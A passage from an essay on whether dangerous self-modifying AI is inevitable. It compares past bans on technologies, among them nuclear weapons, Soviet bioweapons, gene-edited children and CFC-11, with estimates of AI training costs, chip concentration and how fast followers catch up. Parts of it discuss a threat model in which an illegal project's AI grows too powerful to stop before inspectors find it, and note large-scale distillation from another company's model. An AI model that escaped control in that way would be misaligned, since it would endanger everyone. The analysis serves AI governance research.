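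The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a narrower test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This test excludes machines that were too expensive. The cases that remain are closer to that of a company that would keep the profits from a dangerous AI while everyone shared the risk.

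The narrower test leaves a much shorter list. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three cases that the group has investigated, 11 plausible ones that it has not, and three further oddities, such as the slow start of nuclear weapons research in the Second World War. Jeffrey Heninger investigated the three:

- Geoengineering, or cooling the planet on purpose, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments.
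- Nuclear power could save thousands of lives a year in countries that restrict it. Italy banned it, and in the United States safety rules have multiplied the cost of building a plant by about ten.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one until several vaccines had already won approval.

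The sums are huge, but it is unclear who could have collected them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation, because the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion or closer to $1 trillion. Companies could have collected some of the gains, since switching from coal to nuclear power could save tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States. But much of the benefit of nuclear power would be better public health, which is hard for any one company to profit from, and a vaccine maker might not have earned much more by selling doses a month or two earlier. AI companies expect to collect a good part of what their products are worth, so AI is probably more tempting to them than geoengineering or nuclear power was to anyone.

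The geoengineering case also shows that a taboo maintained by a small profession can be fragile. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Still, two decades later nobody has deployed the technology on a large scale, so restraint on use can survive the collapse of a taboo on research. This offers some reassurance about geoengineering but very little about self-modifying AI, because there the research itself is the dangerous part.

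These counts can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody knows how many technologies belong in the denominator. Maas stresses one side of this selection problem, which makes restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop and mostly forget the ones that were never built. Those who do learn of an unbuilt weapon tend to assume it would never have worked.

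The evidence for restraint also has a selection problem. Maas and AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, and neither made a matching list of cases in which people gave in to temptation. Broken bans also leave few traces when the violators are competent. The Soviet Union ran one of the largest weapons programmes of the twentieth century in breach of a treaty for well over a decade before outsiders had good evidence of it. The collections therefore refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they can't be used to estimate how likely people are to restrain the next technology.

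### Grace's case for slowing AI

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that slowing AI is an ordinary thing to attempt, because societies regularly slow down valuable technologies. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. She complains that people who feared extinction spent years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence while dismissing delay as unrealistic.

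Some progress is slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. Penicillin does show that a valuable technology can go undeveloped for years, but hardly anybody had recognised its value, whereas AI is already attracting investment.

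Grace's stronger argument is that a machine that would probably kill its maker isn't valuable. People avoid eating sand without a treaty because almost nobody gains by eating it. If AI were that dangerous, knowledge of the danger might be enough to keep people from building it, provided everyone had it.

For intermediate levels of danger, Grace offers a small game. Building AI costs 1. Someone who builds it alone takes 10 from the other player, but if anybody builds there is a probability p of a disaster that costs each player 10. If the rival abstains, building is worth

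10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p,

and abstaining is worth 0, so building pays when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is worth −1 − 10p and abstaining is worth −10, so building pays when p is below 90%. Grace uses p = 50%, which makes the game a trust dilemma. Below 45% it is an ordinary arms race, and above 90% nobody should build at all.

On these payoffs, a government that believes the risk is 10% is therefore clearly better off racing. To change that, the loss from disaster would have to exceed 80, or eight times the loss from falling behind the rival. Grace admits that the numbers are invented and that human extinction is far worse than ten times a research budget.

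In a more elaborate model of Grace's, your rival is racing and spends nothing on safety, your values are somewhat better than your rival's, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and your safety research is half as useful to your rival as it is to you. Even under these conditions, which seem to favor racing, your best strategy in the model is to put everything into safety and lose, because that gets the likely winner halfway to a safe design. This result depends on the rival actually using your research, and Grace calls the models flawed. They still undermine the common assumption that a rival's haste automatically justifies your own.

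Grace also observes that countries with quite different cultures have often ended up equally cautious about the same technology, such as the genetic modification of people, without any formal agreement. This suggests that restraint may not require a world government. But caution in most countries doesn't stop the others from going ahead.

### Nuclear weapons spread slowly, but North Korea got them

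Carl Robichaud, who makes grants on nuclear risk, recounts early forecasts of the bomb's spread in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. A survey of studies written between 1949 and 1964 found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country physically able to build a bomb had yet resisted doing so.

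John F. Kennedy made the best-known predictions of nuclear proliferation. In an October 1960 election debate, he warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by 1964 (quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). Five had one at the end of that year. In March 1963, he said he feared there would be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963).

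Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is fewer than President Kennedy warned of, and people often cite the gap as proof that a technology everyone calls inevitable can be contained. But his forecast did not quite fail, because it was conditional. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear testing and said that the weapons would spread "unless we are successful", and he got a partial test ban within months. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had been more cautious. It named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973, and four of them (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built one.

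Forecasters overestimated how many countries would want the bomb badly enough to build it, but they also underestimated how fast a determined country could do so. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and considered 1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one a few months after that estimate.

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan, failed. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put atomic energy under international authority. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, wrote afterwards that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that writers on AI have drawn from this episode, including that a plan which locks in one nation's lead will not look fair to its rivals.

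Later efforts worked better. In 1964 President Johnson appointed a committee on nuclear proliferation (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). The committee wrote that a major American effort could halt or at least slow the spread of nuclear weapons (U.S. State Department, *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*), and its work helped lead to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty lets five states keep their weapons and forbids the rest to acquire them. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. It became a stronger barrier after India's test in 1974, when exporters tightened their controls and the superpowers pressured their allies. The threat of sanctions, and occasionally of air strikes, discouraged others. Robichaud thinks a general norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these.

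*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its six. So about two thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, but ten of the 17 that launched a programme (59%) did. The record is much stronger evidence that governments can be persuaded not to start than that anyone can stop them afterwards.

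North Korea is the clearest example. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, records in its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) that the country joined the treaty in December 1985 and accepted full inspections in April 1992. North Korea declared its nuclear material the following month, and IAEA inspectors took samples at a nearly finished plant for reprocessing spent fuel. According to a history by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the samples did not match the declaration, which suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium.

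Inspectors therefore caught the cheating within months, and it made little difference in the end. North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty in January 2003. As the International Peace Institute (2010) relates, it then tested weapons in 2006 and 2009, and the Security Council imposed sanctions after each test. The world had 14 years between the first discrepancies and the first explosion. By January 2026 the country had perhaps 60 warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and enough material for at least 30 more. (SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.)

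The non-proliferation regime is also less healthy than the count of nine nuclear-armed states suggests. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and that in May a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time running. Great Decisions (2026), an American foreign policy guide, describes non-proliferation as voluntary restraint that countries maintain because they feel safer with it. If they stop feeling safer, another round of proliferation could follow. A defender of the regime writing in the Taipei Times (2024) argues, more modestly, that the rate of spread matters as much as the number of states. That standard is fair for nuclear weapons because the world has had eighty years to adapt to them.

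### The Soviet programme that broke the bioweapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Part of it operated through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Much of their work looked like legitimate microbiology from the outside.

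The first serious clue came in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter only after the Soviet collapse, when they showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then two insiders had defected. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, went to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, went to the United States in 1992. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year and ordered an end to it, but Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

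Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, counts the convention as a success for restraint, but an easy one, because germ weapons offered no commercial profit and states already had better weapons. Both points are true, and they make the Soviet violation more worrying, because a superpower with thousands of nuclear warheads still broke a ban on weapons it hardly needed.

Alibek later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and stopped believing it only when he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. The trust dilemma failed because Soviet restraint depended on believing that the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, and without inspections the United States had no way to convince them. Negotiators tried for years to add inspections to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The ban completely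 failed to stop the Soviet programme, but it did limit the spread of germ weapons. So far as anyone knows, most countries never tried to make any, and the Soviet Union never used its own on a large scale.

### Cloned children and gene-edited children

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Many governments soon outlawed the same procedure in people. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, in 2005, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Even so, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement, claimed one in December 2002 but never let independent scientists test the claim.

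The ban on human cloning is one of the few with no known violations, and it has lasted almost thirty years. The biology seems to be within reach, since Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but hardly anyone wants a clone, which is probably the main reason the ban has held. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and parents who cannot conceive have better options. Sharpe adds that human development is slow, so anyone who tried would wait years to learn whether the child was healthy.

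Editing the genes of an embryo is more tempting because it might prevent disease. In November 2018 a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found a planned trial in a Chinese registry, and the biophysicist He Jiankui announced almost at once that twin girls had already been born from edited embryos. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to make them resistant to HIV. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that makes some people resistant, and doctors already had safer ways to keep an HIV-positive father from infecting his children. A third child from an edited embryo was born in 2019.

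He Jiankui's team was small and used equipment found in many laboratories and fertility clinics. Chinese guidelines forbade the work and most of the profession publicly opposed it, but outsiders learned about it too late to stop the team. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo.

Punishment deterred imitators, at least for a while. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo, but several companies had begun working towards one. The American start-up Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research correcting genes in embryos, and said it would not try to start a pregnancy unless the research showed that the method was safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio had similar ambitions. Congress blocks clinical trials of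 embryo editing in the United States by forbidding the drug regulator to consider applications for them, a ban it must renew every year. In May 2025, scientific societies responded to the new interest by calling for a ten-year international moratorium.

He Jiankui's experiment broke the rule against creating gene-edited children but did not end it. The birth of three such children did not by itself make a fourth more likely. Since then, money and better tools have weakened the restraint.

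### The banned gas that came back

CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to stop producing it, with the last deadline in 2010. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly for decades.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012. They inferred this from the amount of CFC-11 in the air, which was falling more slowly than expected. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the increase, so the most likely cause was new, illegal production.

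To find the source, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, many of whom freely admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and models of the wind, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for roughly half of the global rise. The rest may have come from any region the stations did not cover.

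The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level, and global emissions were falling again. If the decline lasted, the episode would delay the recovery of the ozone layer only slightly.

Of the five cases, this one gives the strongest support for a ban. Many small violators with a real commercial motive broke the ban, and it still recovered. They could hide their factories, but the gas spread through air that anyone can sample. The government of the country where they worked had no wish to defend them. Detection took about six years, but the delay was tolerable because ozone loss depends on the total amount of gas released, so stopping late was still worthwhile.

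### Mirror-image bacteria

Most of life's large molecules come in one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. Chemists can make some molecules in the opposite form, and for years a few biologists hoped to build a whole bacterium from such molecules.

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that researchers not try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells themselves, and the group thought that building one was at least a decade away. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting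 off many of their defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and with enough nutrients it might spread without limit. The scientists saw no reason to stop work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs.

At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, participants widely agreed that no one should make a living mirror organism, but they agreed much less on where research should stop before that point. The hardest dispute was over making a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help produce drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

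Nobody has broken the restraint yet, but nobody could have, so the case can't show that restraint works. It does contradict the common view that scientists always pursue an exciting result until somebody stops them. The risk is quite similar to that of AI, since a single organism that reproduces in the wild might be enough to cause the whole catastrophe. The sacrifice is much less similar, because the biologists were giving up a distant project with few jobs and no customers, and could keep most of the useful chemistry.

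### How the cases compare with AI

| Case | What a violator needs | When outsiders found out | Gain from violating | Would one violation do the full harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons (North Korea) | A state programme lasting many years | 14 years before the first test | Large for a threatened government | No |
| Soviet bioweapons | Tens of thousands of staff in that case, though a smaller effort could be dangerous | After more than a decade | Doubtful | Possibly, with a contagious agent |
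| Gene-edited children | A small team and a fertility clinic | After the first births | Small so far | No |
| CFC-11 | Small chemical plants | About six years after emissions rose | Cheaper foam | No |
| Mirror bacteria | At least a decade of specialist work, as of 2024 | No violation known | Small | Possibly |

Whether a violation was detected depended on whether it left a trace that others could recognise, not on its size. Biopreparat was enormous but stayed hidden because its buildings could have been making vaccines, while instruments in another country detected a few small factories. AI Impacts raises this problem for AI, arguing that it becomes clear fairly early that somebody is building a nuclear reactor, whereas a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development is spread over tens of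 firms and countries, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology. Robichaud is more hopeful, because training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power and large clusters of machines are easy to locate.

The expected gain better distinguishes the cases where restraint held from those where it failed. Restraint has held best where the banned technology was worth little to anyone, as with human cloning. Human-level AI would be worth a great deal in money and power, and the only case in the table of comparable value is nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. Maas lists other features that helped past restraint and that AI mostly lacks: a long development period without profitable products, a single institution in charge, and a public that disliked the idea. Sharpe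 also notes that several of the best-known agreements date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for making them.

A ban on powerful AI might also have to tolerate fewer failures than past bans did. AI Impacts observes that most past risks grew with the amount people built, so that two nuclear plants are about twice as worrying as one. If a single powerful AI could endanger everybody, a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough. By that standard, the effort to contain nuclear weapons failed in 1949, or in 1945 if the first builder counts. The later restraint, though impressive, only limited how many more states acquired them.

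Only cases with no violations at all are relevant to the claim that nobody would ever build the AI, and they are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose, for example, that there is a fixed chance each year that somebody clones a human. If that chance were 1%, the probability of thirty years without a clone would be 74%. If it were 9.5%, that probability would still be 5%, but the probability of another fifty years without one would be below 1%. Thirty years is therefore too short to distinguish a ban that will last for centuries from one that will probably fail within a decade.

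So the history doesn't refute the claim that human-level self-modifying AI will inevitably be built someday, but it is stronger evidence against claims that it will inevitably be built by a particular date. Experts who called the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable were wrong about most countries for more than sixty years, and in that time governments turned a weak treaty into a much stronger one. Even a ban that fails after forty years gives everyone those forty years, but Grace complains that people treat any delay short of forever as no delay, and any regulation that misses one project as worthless.

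The premise that one failure is enough also needs more support than it usually gets. It rests on the surpassing and displacement claims, not on the historical record, since the first violation didn't bring the worst outcome in any of these cases. An illegal project that produced a human-level AI would kill everyone only if the AI or its successors became too powerful to stop before anyone found it. If that took several years, inspectors might have time to do what the Chinese authorities did with the foam factories. If it took a few weeks, even an early warning like the one in North Korea would be little help, because inspectors there knew about the programme for 14 years and nobody managed to stop it.

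Secrecy and resolve both depend on the resources a violator needs. A project that requires a national effort and years of construction gives others time to notice and bargain, though they may not use it well. If it needed only a small team and equipment that many institutions already own, the nearest precedent would be the case of He Jiankui, whom the authorities caught and punished after the gene-edited children had been born.

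## Measurements of who could build it, and how fast the cost falls

He Jiankui needed only a small team and a fertility clinic to produce gene-edited babies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger from superintelligence, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that building a world-destroying AI will also keep getting easier. He writes that people can't just decide not to build it, because "GPUs are everywhere" (the graphics chips also used to train AI) and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicts that two years after the leading actor is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. If all the powerful actors hold back, he expects weaker and weaker ones to become able to do it, with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. On this view, restraint only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

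In *On Inevitability*, Borretti contrasts the two frontier companies of the 2026 AI industry with the old picture of a lone genius with a "seed AI in a basement". His description is compatible with Yudkowsky's, because Borretti is describing who can build an AI first and Yudkowsky is describing who can build it later. Testing Yudkowsky's claim therefore requires measuring how much it costs to build the best AI now and how fast the cost of rebuilding it falls.

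### What the best models cost

A developer makes a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 by running one very large calculation, the training run, on thousands of specialised chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the cost of the largest runs, mainly by adding the cost of energy to the cost of the share of the chips' working life that each run used up. This total had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), a rate that would take it past $1 billion by 2027. A chart by Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, extends the series to July 2026 and shows the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

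These prices are rough, because companies rarely disclose how much computing they did or on which machines. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), so someone may well have done a larger run since without disclosing its size.

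Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turn operations into dollars with a simple formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a utilisation (the fraction of that speed reached in practice) of 15–35% for the main stage of training, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour per chip. On these assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.1 billion at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, and between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion across the full ranges. They chose the ranges for Chinese companies, whose chips exchange data more slowly than the American versions, and a rental price includes the owner's profit, so it isn't surprising that the estimate is higher than the figure in Poleg's chart. Even so, an estimate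 like this could be off by a factor of several in either direction.

The final training run is also a small part of the cost. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went into the final runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Being first therefore costs perhaps ten times as much as the final run, and a developer who already knows what works might avoid much of the extra cost.

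If followers skip it, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai, also a follower, has a share similar to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% excluding its video models, whose cost is especially uncertain. Three companies are too few to establish whether followers skip it.

Total spending has grown even faster than the price of a run. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (You, 2026, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). It plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, according to its filing to go public (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These sums include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what it costs to develop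 a model. Serving customers took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

How many organisations could pay depends on which of these prices matters. Hundreds of companies and most national governments could pay several hundred million dollars for one training run. Far fewer could build a one-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* says costs $38 billion up front, and fewer still could keep up with a rival that spends that much every year. Competing at the frontier means funding a whole research programme, so the price of a single run understates the money needed.

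### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five largest developers use for research, training and serving customers. It combines the companies' statements about electrical power with financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

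| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this kind of hardware and rent it from cloud companies. A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent a data centre instead of building one, if it found a company willing to rent to it.

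The claim that "GPUs are everywhere" is still partly right. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, and some of it will soon be in countries that have no frontier developer. The Emirati company G42 would own a site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates that Epoch AI expects to reach two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, more than any single site has today. That compute would be within reach of a third government.

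China is the only other country near the frontier. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei, which runs the Horinger site, doesn't publish the site's capacity, so Cottier and Bye bought satellite photographs, counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat they could remove, and hence how much power the computers inside could draw. They could tell which buildings were running from moving fans and a plume of vapour, and they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

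Horinger's estimated capacity was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, or 3% to 12% across the interval if Colossus 2's figure is treated as exact. Epoch AI thinks two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The ranking within China is not quite settled, because the earlier Epoch AI table that lists the Emirati site also gives about 130,000 for one of Alibaba's sites. Even that would be less than an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 in early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

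The gap looks different when measured as a delay. In August 2024 the largest AI data centre in the world, one of Google's, had about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached its present size in August 2026, so a Chinese company working under American export controls matched the 2024 record two years later, which is also the lag Yudkowsky gave. The gap in computing capacity is so wide because the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

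One site can't represent a whole country, though, and chip supply is probably a better measure. All the 910C chips (Huawei's main AI chip) sold by the end of March 2026 total roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, about 60% of Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. One obstacle is the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

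Nvidia depends on a narrow supply chain too. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips outside China, and only the Dutch company ASML can make the machines that print their finest circuits. Three companies make most of the memory. Anyone trying to build such an AI could hardly set up a private source of chips unnoticed, which is why most proposals for a ban involve tracking chips.

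But concentration depends on policy. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A change in the law could reduce concentration far more. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that supports the export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

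The world's stock of AI chips is also growing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports slower growth in the capacity sold each quarter, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At either rate, an amount of compute that only the richest company owns today will be fairly ordinary within a decade.

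### How followers keep up with far less

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Within two years, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released models that did about as well or better on most tests. Yudkowsky expected five other actors to catch up with the leader in that time, and six did, though his forecast was about AI capable of destroying the world.

The lag has since been shorter than the difference in resources would suggest. An open-weight model has public trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. In October 2026, the best such model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025, about 4% of what OpenAI spent in 2024. It may have spent much more on GLM-5.3, which came later, but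 China's six leading AI companies together still earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The index covers only one kind of skill, and a model can do well on published tests but be less useful in practice. Six months is also a bigger gap when AI is improving quickly. Still, a very large advantage in compute has so far given the leaders a lead of only months.

These abilities reach hardware that people have at home soon afterward. Somala and Emberson (2025), in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, found that the best open-weight models that run on a single gaming chip costing about $2,500 matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on several tests. The comparison is more than a year old and mostly involved answering questions. The lag may be longer for the systems that companies now use, which work on a task for hours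 and often run many copies at once.

Running a model and training it have very different costs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measured the lowest price at which any AI could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to a $50,000 car selling for $296 two years later. These prices are for using a model that somebody has already trained. They matter for the claim about building because others could skip the training if a model were stolen or published. If the first human-level self-modifying AI were open-weight, anyone who could afford to run it could use it, however few organisations were able to train it.

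Distillation helps followers with the training itself. A developer puts a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model picks up skills that the stronger one's developer had to work out through costly trial and error. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. They also mention weaker evidence about Z.ai, whose GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude but might have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

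Followers also read papers, hire people who worked for the leaders, and hear rumours about what succeeded. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. All of these shortcuts depend on somebody having gone first, so the measured lags show how fast others catch up with a leader who keeps going. They are good evidence that one company could not keep such an AI to itself for long. We can infer much less from them about a ban that also stopped the leader, because the others would then have no stronger model to distil and no proof that such an AI can be built.

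### Better methods, and whom they help

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a given amount of compute yields, improves even when developers have no leader to copy. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute a developer needs for the same result falls by a factor of 2.8 each year.

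Small developers may have gained much less than that. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of those years to measure how much each one helped. Together, the inventions they tested improved small models' efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and they estimated that the untested ones added less than another factor of ten. The total gain is below a factor of 100, while the earlier estimates implied about 22,000 over the same period.

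Further experiments explained most of the difference. The biggest single improvement was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so it is enormous in a frontier training run and modest in a small one. Over 11 years, a 22,000-fold gain averages about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain averages only about 1.5-fold.

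This weakens the argument from diffusion but doesn't refute it. Yudkowsky's weaker actors are the ones who work at small scale, and many of the published improvements would help them little. But as chips get cheaper, these actors can afford larger runs, and a hobbyist today can afford runs that would have been leading research in 2012.

### How long until a small group could afford it

These rates can be combined in a short calculation. Suppose a training run that produces the dangerous AI would cost C₀ today, and that the cost of getting the same result falls by a factor of f every year. After t years it costs C₀/fᵗ. It fits within a budget B when C₀/fᵗ = B, so the wait is

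t = ln(C₀/B) / ln f.

Before a group with $10 million can afford a $10 billion run, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. The wait in years is ln 1,000, about 6.9, divided by ln f. That is a little over 6 years if f is 3 (ln f is about 1.1) and about 26 years if f is 1.3 (ln f is about 0.26).

| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Roughly what it would take | Years from $10 billion to $10 million |
|---|---|---|
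| 3 | Cheaper chips, and methods improving as they have at the frontier | 6 |
| 2 | Cheaper chips, and methods improving as they have for small models | 10 |
| 1.3 | Cheaper chips only | 26 |
| 1.1 | Very slow progress in both | 72 |

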